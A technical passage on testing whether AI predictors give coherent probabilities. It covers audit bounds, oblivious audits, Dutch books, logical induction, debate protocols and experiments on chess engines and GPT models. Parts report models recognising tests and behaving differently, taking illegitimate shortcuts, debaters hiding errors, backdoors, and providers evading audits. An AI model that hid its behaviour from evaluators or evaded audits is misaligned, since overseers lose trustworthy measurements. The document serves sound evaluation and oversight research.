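2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited).

An audit that covers 10% of each group leaves a possible difference of 1.8, whichever people the auditor asks about and whatever the answers are. When the model can be any function, an answer about one person doesn't restrict the answer about anyone else, so the new model could accept all the remaining people in one group and reject all the remaining people in the other. Therefore no audit, adaptive or not, can do better than random sampling with the same number of people from each group.

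Random sampling is the best strategy here but achieves very little. If the model can't change, 400 random queries about a population of a million, divided equally between two groups, are enough to estimate the gap to within about 0.1. If the platform can replace the model, a difference of 1.9992 is still possible after the same 400 queries.

Real model classes can't fit every possible set of answers, but large ones come close. Godinot and colleagues prove a similar result for models that can fit any audit set of moderate size and still generalise well. They also measured the possible difference for 500 configurations of four common model types, with audits covering 10% of each dataset. The difference grew with the model's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary answers, and came close to 2 for the highest-capacity models on two of the three datasets.

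The theorem concerns demographic parity, so applying it to coherence is an inference, but the same reasoning works for deadlines. Suppose the tester asks about any 100 of the 1,000 weeks and finds the forecasts coherent. A replacement model could keep those 100 answers and give steadily falling forecasts for the other 900 weeks. About 90% of its forecasts would have to change to become coherent, whichever 100 weeks the tester chose.

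This is consistent with the results on query budgets, where 105 well-chosen queries could be as effective as 2,450 random ones on a list of a million forecasts, because those results assume that the answers are fixed before the test and stay the same afterwards. Choosing queries well is useful only if the provider can't replace the model.

### Telling tests from ordinary use

A predictor that can recognise a test effectively has two sets of answers, one for testers and one for users, and the tester samples only the first. A random sample still gives a correct bound on the violation rate in tests, and a property tester still gives a correct verdict on the answers it can reach, but neither provides a guarantee about the answers users see.

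Partial recognition weakens a bound without destroying it. Suppose a predictor recognises a share s of the tester's checks and answers those coherently, and that it is no more likely to recognise a check on which it would otherwise contradict itself. If its violation rate in ordinary use is r, the tester observes a rate of (1 − s)r. The upper bound after m clean checks then rises from about 3/m to

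3 ÷ [m(1 − s)].

The reasoning of current models often includes a suspicion that they are being tested. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models in a safety test about respecting warnings with the same models in similar situations from real coding work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of tests and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real use. If a predictor recognised 83.7% of consistency checks and answered them all coherently, the bound would be about six times weaker, at 0.6% instead of 0.1% after 3,000 clean checks.

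This calculation assumes that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, which isn't always true. All six of OpenAI's models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases and real cases were only roughly matched, but the result shows that recognition can bias a test in either direction.

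Other evidence suggests that models can behave better when they are observed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by taking an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single task.

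A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic's audits look at Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic thinks that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

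The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, also tests new models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

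None of these studies measured coherence, so we don't know whether suspicion makes a model's probabilities more coherent or less. Consistency checks are probably easy to recognise, though. Few users ask for the probability of an event and then of its negation, and even fewer do so hundreds of times in the same format.

### Making the predictor stateless

The most useful defence is to test a predictor whose answers can't depend on earlier queries. Such a stateless predictor is equivalent to a fixed table of answers, or of answer probabilities if it responds randomly. This rules out the adversary in the online manipulation model, who changes answers during the test. A tester can then always determine in principle whether the predictor is coherent by reading the whole table, which may not be enough when answers can change during the test.

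A language model isn't stateless by default, so the tester has to put each question in a separate session and turn off any memory that carries over between sessions. Any tools the model can use mustn't give it access to a record of earlier queries. The provider also has to freeze the weights and any standing instructions, because otherwise users may get a different model from the one tested.

The provider can commit to a set of weights by publishing a cryptographic digest, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the weights. The provider should do this before the tester draws any checks. The digest alone doesn't prove that the provider used those weights to answer the tester or the public, so someone has to verify that separately.

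A stateless predictor can still recognise a test by its wording. A question in the style of a benchmark and the same question in a user's words are different inputs, so the answers may differ. But if the tester sends exactly the text that a user sent, with the same surrounding context, the predictor must give the same answer, or give each possible answer with the same probability.

### Checks drawn from real traffic

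Predictors' ability to anticipate tests is a strong reason to draw checks from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, note that most safety evaluations are unrepresentative, cover too little and are recognisable as tests. Their method, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also describes, replays past conversations with a new model before its release. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has also begun building test scenarios from real internal transcripts, though it doesn't consider realistic tests sufficient by themselves.

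A model can still detect that a conversation is being replayed. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulated output of its tools, even when the conversation is real. Newer models may see that a test is artificial even if it seemed realistic to older ones.

Another difficulty is that a consistency check needs at least two related questions, and a user has usually asked only one of them. The tester can write the other, but then that question is artificial. The tester can also search the log for related questions from different users. Paraphrases and different deadlines for the same event should be fairly easy to find, while exact negations will be rarer. The log also contains the answers those users received, so the tester can check them without asking the predictor anything, and the predictor can't have treated those questions as a test.

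### Audits that hide which answers count

Regulators often can't test in secret, because they need the provider's cooperation. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues designed their oblivious audit for this situation. It prevents the provider from learning which answers the auditor examines:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a digest that commits it to those answers.
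3. The auditor picks a random subset and fetches only those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method in which the provider's computer processes an encrypted request without revealing which entries the auditor wants.

The retrieval is practical, taking about a millisecond per entry from a 128 KiB database and less than four seconds from an 8 GiB one.

The paper compares this with an ordinary audit of demographic parity, in which a provider changes some answers to hide an unfair gap. In an ordinary audit of 400 people, half from each group, changing two answers can be enough to hide a gap that exceeds the permitted limit by 0.01. In an oblivious audit, the provider has to change answers throughout the candidate set. Let d be the gap in that set, τ the permitted gap, n the size of the smaller group in the audited subset and N its size in the candidate set. The provider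 can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by changing

(|d| − τ + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)) × N

answers, provided that τ is at least as large as the square root. With 2,000 candidates in two equal groups, 400 audited answers and δ = 0.05, this is 220 answers instead of two.

To detect the changes, the auditor includes canaries, questions whose real answers the auditor already knows, for instance from the provider's public service. Suppose there are five canaries, and the provider has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one. The auditor then catches the provider with probability 2% in the ordinary audit, where the provider changes 0.5% of the answers, and 37% in the oblivious one, where it changes 11%.

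The second figure is probably too optimistic. The theorem proves that 220 changes are enough to pass, but the provider may need fewer. If both groups get "yes" about half the time, a normal approximation suggests that about 84 changes would be enough, and the chance of detection would then be 16%. That is still eight times the chance in the ordinary audit.

In the paper's experiments, a provider tries to hide half of its unfairness. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, hiding half the racial gap takes 39 changes in an ordinary audit. For the oblivious audit, the formula calls for more than 156 changes, so the paper assumes 156, which would remove the gap from the candidate set entirely. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rises from 68% to 90%, but on a hate speech dataset where the smaller group makes up 8% of the candidates, it rises only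 from 1.5% to 2.8%.

The same protocol could support consistency checks, although the paper doesn't discuss them. Suppose the candidates are 1,000 events and their negations. Once the provider has committed to all 2,000 answers, it can't adapt later answers to earlier queries, so when the auditor chooses 50 pairs to check, this is the inspection game with uniform drawing. But the provider can still correct contradictions before it commits and continue giving the contradictory answers to its users. If 100 pairs are contradictory, it has to change at least 100 of the 2,000 answers, and 50 canaries of the same quality would expose this with 87% probability. If only one pair is contradictory, the chance of detection is 2%.

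A stronger protocol would have the provider run its model on encrypted questions, so that it wouldn't even know the candidate set. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues consider this currently too slow and cumbersome for most purposes.

Access to a model's internals may help more than extra queries in catching a provider who substitutes answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reported a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. They then trained detectors to spot the false reports, varying the detectors' size, the number of queries and how much of each model the detectors could see. Access mattered most, especially access to the layers closest to the input. This remains to be tested on large language models, but it suggests that an auditor who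 suspects substitution should ask for access before asking for more queries.

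## What adversarial search can and cannot guarantee

If an adversarial search finds a violation, the predictor is incoherent, no matter how the search was done. Anyone can ask the same predictor the same few questions and check the arithmetic. A tester can therefore use an untrusted red-team model for the search, because this check would expose a false report.

An adversarial search that finds no violation does not put an upper bound on the violation rate, even after a million questions. Clean random checks do, because they come from a known query distribution. An optimiser chooses each question in response to earlier answers, so all million may be variations on a few topics, and nobody knows how likely it was to reach a violation elsewhere. A failed search limits the largest violation, Δ, only if the search is complete, meaning that it finds a violation whenever one exists.

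### Complete searches on a fixed list

A complete search is possible for a fixed list of events with known logical relations. The linear program described earlier finds the largest guaranteed profit from a Dutch book against the stated probabilities, so a maximum of zero proves that the probabilities for the listed events are coherent.

*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives an example of incoherence that an incomplete search can miss. A doctor believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, and studies find each gene in 60% of patients. A predictor that accepts both gives probability 0.6 to each gene and probability 1 to three statements, one for each pair of genes, such as "the patient has gene 1 or gene 2". Any five of these six answers are coherent, so a search limited to five questions at a time finds nothing. All six together are incoherent,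 because the first three imply that patients have 1.8 of the genes on average, while the other three imply that every patient has at least two.

To exploit this, a bettor buys a bet on each gene for 60 cents and sells a bet on each pair statement for $1. The bettor receives $3.00 and pays $1.80, and so starts with $1.20.

| Genes the patient has | Gene bets pay the bettor | Bettor pays on pair bets | Final profit |
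|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $1.20 |
| 1 | $1 | $2 | $0.20 |
| 2 | $2 | $3 | $0.20 |
| 3 | $3 | $3 | $1.20 |

Three genes give only eight atoms to check, but n logically unrelated events give 2ⁿ. A computer that checks a billion atoms per second needs a millionth of a second for 10 events, 37 years for 60 events and 40 trillion years for 100.

Better algorithms avoid listing every atom. The one Finger describes starts with a few possible worlds and finds the best bets against the stated probabilities in those worlds. A logic solver then looks for another possible world in which these bets would earn less. If it finds one, the algorithm adds that world and recalculates the bets. If no such world exists and the bets still make a profit, they are a Dutch book. If the profit falls to zero, the answers are coherent. This search is complete and can be fast in practice, but it may still take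 exponential time on some lists.

There is probably no way to avoid this entirely, because deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Coherence is in NP because any 100 coherent answers can be reproduced by assigning weights to at most 101 worlds, and anyone can check the result by adding the weights.

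Deciding coherence is also at least as hard as any other problem in NP. If a predictor gives probability 1 to every statement on a list, its answers are coherent exactly when some possible world makes all the statements true. Deciding whether such a world exists is the satisfiability problem, and every problem in NP can be reduced to it. A method that quickly decided coherence for every list would therefore solve them all quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Finger adds that coherence remains NP-complete even for some kinds of statements whose satisfiability is easy to decide. If the rules can combine probabilities under different conditions, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder.

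Long lists of events partly reverse the asymmetry between finding a contradiction and not finding one, because coherence always has a short proof but incoherence may not. Verifying a Dutch book over 100 events means confirming that it profits in every possible world, which can be as hard as the original problem. A tester should therefore ask the searcher for the smallest contradiction it can find, because a violation that involves only four questions is easy to check.

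A tester can also settle for checking every set of questions up to a certain size. A list of 100 questions has about 1.2 billion sets of six, so a computer can test them all. If every set passes, there is no contradiction among six or fewer answers, but there may be one among seven or more.

### Logical induction

Full coherence would require assigning probability 1 to every mathematical theorem, which no algorithm can do because no program can decide which statements are provable. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore sets a weaker standard, under which Dutch books may exist but no efficient strategy can keep profiting from them. It gives the fullest theory of what it means for a predictor to withstand adversarial testing.

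The setting is a market that runs forever. Each day the predictor publishes a price for every statement, and a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true. A separate process publishes a growing list of proved theorems. A trader is a program that places buy and sell orders each day. The theory considers traders that run in polynomial time, meaning that their computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

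Orders may depend on the day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. Without this restriction, no predictor could succeed. For example, suppose a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would profit at any price. If the trader's orders must change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price at which it does neither.

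We judge a trader by valuing its holdings in every world that the published theorems leave possible. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. For example, suppose the predictor always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader risks less than $50 before then. On that day it holds 100 shares that cost $50 and are worth $100, and it gains another 50 cents every day afterwards.

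A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the holdings are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

A logical inductor is a predictor that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be one. Each day, their algorithm adds more traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders. It limits each trader's losses with a budget and combines the traders into one firm, giving less weight to those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, and the algorithm's prices prevent that.

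A logical inductor's prices converge, and the limiting prices are coherent. The inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them. If a program can efficiently write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

A logical inductor is not guaranteed to be coherent on a given date. We could replace all its prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and it would still be a logical inductor, because exploitation requires unlimited profit and a trader can make only a limited amount in a million days. A tester checking prices during that time might find both a statement and its negation priced at 95 cents.

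There can't even be a general formula for how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any level below $1, a deadline after which the statement's price would stay above that level if it were a theorem. We could then decide whether any statement was provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. A logical inductor's price for an unprovable statement eventually stays below some limit under $1, so the statement would miss one of its deadlines. But no program can decide provability, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

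Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

A red-team search resembles a single trader that is active for a few days, so other traders may still be able to exploit the predictor even if the search fails. A successful search may only show that the predictor lacks computing power. For instance, 10% is a sensible probability that a very distant digit of π is a 7, even though a tester with a faster computer could construct a Dutch book against a predictor that assigns it.

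### Errors that neither side can locate

A searcher may know that an error exists and still be unable to find it. Researchers ran into this problem in AI debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. One debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check directly. Debaters need this shortcut because an argument written out in steps that a person can judge may be far too long to produce, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains.

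*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports tests of this method with human debaters. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one could factor the number by repeating the process with different values of X.

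If we split the argument into separate claims about every possible divisor up to the square root, it has about 10³⁰⁸ steps, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks a few steps will find them all correct, just as they would in a sound argument. Refusing to trust any argument with a suspected error doesn't help, because a dishonest debater can claim that a sound argument contains an error somewhere.

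Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since the judge might learn that factoring is much harder than checking the honest proof. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, the debater repeatedly adds a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After ten such sub-claims, the argument for a wrong answer contains about five false ones, and even the debater doesn't know which they are.

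They conclude that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would have found an error. This holds if the argument is short enough to check, or if its conclusion is correct unless many steps are wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the second debater an easier task. This debater, the estimator, no longer has to find the error and only has to give reasonable probabilities for where it might be. The other debater, the prover, then looks for mistakes in those probabilities:

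1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is "yes". The prover gets a small reward if its answer matches one drawn at random with that probability.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into q sub-questions.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the answers to the sub-questions.
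4. The protocol draws a set of answers from this distribution and works out what they imply for the question above. On average, the prover gains if the implied probability differs from the estimator's earlier one in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference is in the other direction.
5. The prover picks a sub-question, and steps 2 to 4 are repeated for it. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's distribution.

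Each round before the last is a consistency check in which the prover is the adversarial searcher. If the estimator gave a question 0.8 but its distribution over the sub-questions implies 0.5, a prover that said "too high" gains an average of 0.3 times the round's weight.

A dishonest prover gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument. Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false, neither side can tell which, and the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says its estimate is too low, the prover gains 0.1 if the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The sub-claim is true nine times out of ten, so the average gain is zero.

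An honest prover, however, needs an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any one sub-claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, even if the errors are correlated. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps all being true, a single error can overturn it, and ρ is 1,000.

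The protocol has two guarantees for a debate of depth d:

- Completeness: if the prover can answer every sub-question correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. If these conditions each hold for a share 1 − γ of questions, the guarantee covers at least a share 1 − 2γ.
- Soundness: for every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable.

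The protocol gives each round ρ times the weight of the one before, so that the payoffs exceed the losses accumulated in earlier rounds. If the estimator has been giving false probabilities, it must eventually contradict them or be checked against the human judgment, and an honest prover then gains enough to make up for its losses.

The estimator needs on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² operations, where n is the length of the input, and some of these operations consult the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as comparable to the prover's own effort, because q stays fixed as problems grow. But the number can still be enormous. With nine sub-questions per round, six of which support the conclusion (so ρ is 3), and a depth of 5, an honest prover can secure 1/729. For the theorem to guarantee correct answers on 90% of questions, η must be about 0.00003. The formula, without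 its unknown constant factor, then gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per bit of input. This is an upper bound, so a real estimator might need far fewer.

The theorem also proves only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The estimator depends on the prover's strategy, and the guarantee holds on average over questions. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. The 2026 version corrects this.

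*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limitations. In its protocol, the first debater answers every sub-question. The second debater then either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors, or draws one answer at random to dispute. If the first debater says that two-thirds of a field's papers support a claim when most don't, at least a quarter of the papers said to support it must be misdescribed. Drawing one of those papers at random therefore finds a false statement with probability at least 1/4. A linear program gives the right sampling probabilities for other kinds of arguments.

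Over d rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. With 99 sub-questions per round, the whole argument would have about 9.5 billion final claims to check. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does.

Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it only queries human judgments and doesn't use any structure in them. If the best way to break down a claim has sensitivity ρ at every step, finding a false sub-claim takes on the order of ρ^d queries. In this setting, random draws with well-chosen probabilities are as good as any search, up to a constant factor.

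### What applies to hidden incoherence

A contradiction can be spread over so many answers that no small subset of them proves it. Suppose 1,000 steps together imply a conclusion, and a predictor gives each step probability 0.999 and the conclusion 0. These answers are coherent, because they fit a case where exactly one step is false and each step is equally likely to be the false one. If the predictor gives each step 0.9999 and the conclusion still gets 0, the answers are incoherent, because the chance that any step is false is at most 0.1 and the conclusion should get at least 0.9. But a searcher needs all 1,001 answers to prove the contradiction. If one step is missing, the predictor might have given it probability 0, which would make the answers coherent. A random sample of steps would show that a contradiction is likely, but wouldn't prove it.

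Stability plays the same role here. Random draws can find a contradiction that appears in many separate checks, so a clever searcher mainly saves time. If a contradiction depends on one unusual answer, a searcher who has no clue where to look may have to ask almost every question.

A tester can't require a predictor to spread its contradictions evenly, the way a debate protocol can require the prover to give a stable argument or lose. At most, the tester can ask the developer for an argument that the predictor is coherent, and treat a fragile argument as a failure to show coherence.

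An estimator can win a prover-estimator debate and still be incoherent. Its probabilities only have to withstand a prover of limited strength, on average over a given set of questions. Contradictions can remain on rare questions, or where the prover can't detect them.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model's answers can be altered on some inputs that no efficient querying can find, and that for some types of model even full internal access doesn't reveal the alteration. The paper is about classifiers, but altering a predictor's answer can also make it contradict other answers, so we shouldn't expect any efficient search to find every contradiction in every predictor.

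### When a failed search is informative

A failed search is good evidence if the tester knows how often the same search succeeds when there is something to find. To measure this, the tester can copy the predictor and train a contradiction into some of the copies, for instance by raising the probability of an event from 0.3 to 0.8 without changing the probability of its negation. The searcher then examines all the copies with the same query budget as in the real search, without knowing which ones the tester altered.

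If the searcher finds 18 of 20 planted contradictions, the estimated recovery rate is 90%, with a 95% lower bound of 72%. Finding all 20 raises the lower bound to only 86%. Suppose the tester initially put the chance that the real predictor contains a contradiction of this kind at 50%. If the search finds none, that chance falls to 9% if the recovery rate is 90%, but only to 44% if the rate is 20%.

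The measured rate applies only to contradictions like the planted ones. If the search would find just 30% of the real ones, the chance in this example falls only to 41%, not to 9%. A tester can easily make planted contradictions too obvious. If the tester changes the answer to one exact wording, every paraphrase will conflict with it, whereas a contradiction learned in training may extend to all the paraphrases. The tester should therefore vary the topic, the size of the violation and the number of questions needed to prove it, and report a separate recovery rate for each kind.

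The searcher should also be about as capable as the predictor. A much weaker searcher may not recognise that two statements are logically related, in which case it can't check whether their probabilities are consistent. Barnes and Christiano similarly conclude that if the honest debater in a debate has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only what that debater can verify.

The tester could match the predictor's abilities by using a copy of it as the searcher. But if the predictor is deliberately hiding contradictions, the copy may hide them too. It could report every planted contradiction and omit the predictor's own, so its recovery rate would be misleading. A search by a separately trained model of similar ability would guard against this.

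Access to the predictor's weights can help a searcher find violations. The searcher can calculate which changes to a question are likely to increase a violation, and compare the predictor's internal activity on related questions. The tester can measure the benefit by running the search on the same planted contradictions with and without access.

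## Experiments comparing random and optimised queries

The theorems don't show how much better a search does than random checks in practice. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran an early comparison of random and optimised queries on a chess program. They also tested a legal classifier and two language models. In most later experiments, a language model writes the questions.

### Random boards against a genetic algorithm

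Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that plays at a superhuman level. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). It explores possible continuations before giving a rating, and it plays better when it is allowed more search nodes. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. There are seven such symmetries: three rotations and four reflections.

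Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random positions of this kind, giving both sides the same four pieces. They compared each position's rating with the ratings of its seven transformed versions and recorded the largest difference. With 400 search nodes, the difference exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, 0.25 in 0.6% and 0.75 in 0.02%.

To compare random drawing with search, the number of nodes was raised to 1,600 and each method was allowed 50,000 positions. The search was a genetic algorithm that started with 1,000 random boards. It scored each board by the difference between the ratings of the board and its 180° rotation, selected high-scoring boards, swapped pieces between pairs of them and made small random changes. After at most 20 generations, it started again with new boards. The table shows the share of positions whose difference exceeded each threshold.

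| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drawing | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Search, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Search, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | <0.01% |
| Search, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

Random drawing found more small violations than search did, but fewer large ones. It found about five boards with a difference above 0.75, while each search run found between 40 and 100. Only search found a difference above 1.

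The comparison may not be quite even, because the search scored boards on one symmetry, while the experiment with 200,000 positions used the largest difference over seven. If the random baseline also used seven, each random board had seven chances to exceed a threshold, which could explain much of the baseline's lead on small violations. The table would then also understate the advantage of search on large violations.

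A search's hit rate doesn't estimate the violation rate, because it can be too low or too high. At the 0.05 threshold, the first search run had a hit rate of 8.9%, compared with 15.0% for random drawing. At the 0.75 threshold, its hit rate was 0.09%, about nine times the 0.01% for random drawing. Importance weights could correct this only if the tester knew how likely the search was to examine each board, which depends on all the earlier ratings. The boards are also related to one another. If every population ran for 20 generations, the 50,000 boards came from only three populations, and many of the large violations could be variants of a few ancestors.

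The random figures estimate a violation rate only for these artificial boards. In another check, on 400,000 positions from master-level games, Fluri and colleagues exchanged the roles of White and Black, which also shouldn't affect the rating. The two ratings differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of those positions.

### More computation

Violations slowly became rarer as Leela searched more. Fluri and colleagues measured this by checking whether Leela's rating of the game hardly changed after it played its recommended move. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, reduced violations above 0.05 from 19.5% to 6.5%, and violations above 0.25 from 0.2% to 0.03%.

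On logarithmic scales, the results lie close to straight lines. If the trend continued, reducing violations above 0.05 by a factor of 100 would take about 6,000 times as much search. The same reduction for violations above 0.25 would take about 160 times as much.

Even strong programs make serious errors of this kind. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to 0%.

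Stockfish, another superhuman program, also violated every check in some positions. It had to search about 4.1 million nodes to match Leela's strength with its older, hand-written evaluation function, but only 81,000 with its neural network. At equal strength, the older version violated the symmetry check by more than 0.25 in 1.2% of positions, compared with 3.6% for the neural network version. When Fluri and colleagues limited the older version to 81,000 nodes, its rate rose to 12.4%, which suggests that it had been more consistent because of the extra search rather than a better evaluation function.

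### Rewording the fact that matters most

A search can also succeed with few queries if the tester can see what a model relies on. Fluri and colleagues tested a classifier that reads the facts of a case and predicts whether a state breached the European Convention on Human Rights. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to reword one fact in each of 500 cases, and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same.

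Rewording a randomly chosen fact flipped the verdict only in some cases where the original probability was already close to 50%. Rewording the fact with the most weight in the classifier's final attention layer flipped 50% of the "no breach" verdicts and 7% of the "breach" verdicts. Both methods reworded one fact per case, so the higher flip rate came from access to the model's internals, not from extra queries.

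In another legal test, which used no adversarial search, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 defendants and for ten versions of each with a better or worse criminal record. It refused bail to 78 of the original defendants (5%) but granted it to a version of the same defendant with a worse record.

### Repairing one check at a time

Fluri and colleagues also tried to make language models more coherent by changing their instructions. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 175 questions paired with negations, 104 questions with three paraphrases each, and 51 sets of questions for the conditional rule. They called a violation strong if its score exceeded 0.2. The score for negation is how far the sum of the two probabilities is from 1, and the score for paraphrases is the gap between the highest and lowest answers. The score for the conditional rule is the square root of the gap between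 the two products, so any gap above 0.04 counts as strong, which partly explains the high rates for that rule.

Randomness in the model's answers doesn't explain most of these violations. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times without rewording it, they found fewer than a fifth as many strong violations as when they paraphrased it.

The negation prompt told the model to write down the opposite question and then answer both, so that it would consider the same pair whichever question the tester asked. The paraphrase prompt told it to restate the question in a standard form and answer that. The table gives the share of strong violations.

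| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

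For GPT-4, the negation prompt reduced strong negation violations from 19 to 5. Strong violations of the other two rules each rose by five, from 13 to 18 and from 30 to 35. Increases this small could be chance, since five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. Fluri and colleagues call the result a small bit of evidence that improving one check doesn't necessarily improve consistency in general. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the negation prompt raised paraphrase violations but lowered violations of the conditional rule.

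The experiment shows that a predictor tuned to a known check can do much better on that check without becoming more coherent on others. A tester who ran only negation checks would have seen GPT-4's strong violations fall by almost three-quarters. However, the experiment doesn't prove that improving coherence on one rule reduces it on others.

A predictor that answers 50% to every question makes no real forecasts, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules and the rule that splits a probability by cases. It fails additivity, because it would give three candidates, exactly one of whom will win, a total probability of 150%. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing the checks for each question at random during training, or having an adversarial model write checks that the predictor is likely to fail.

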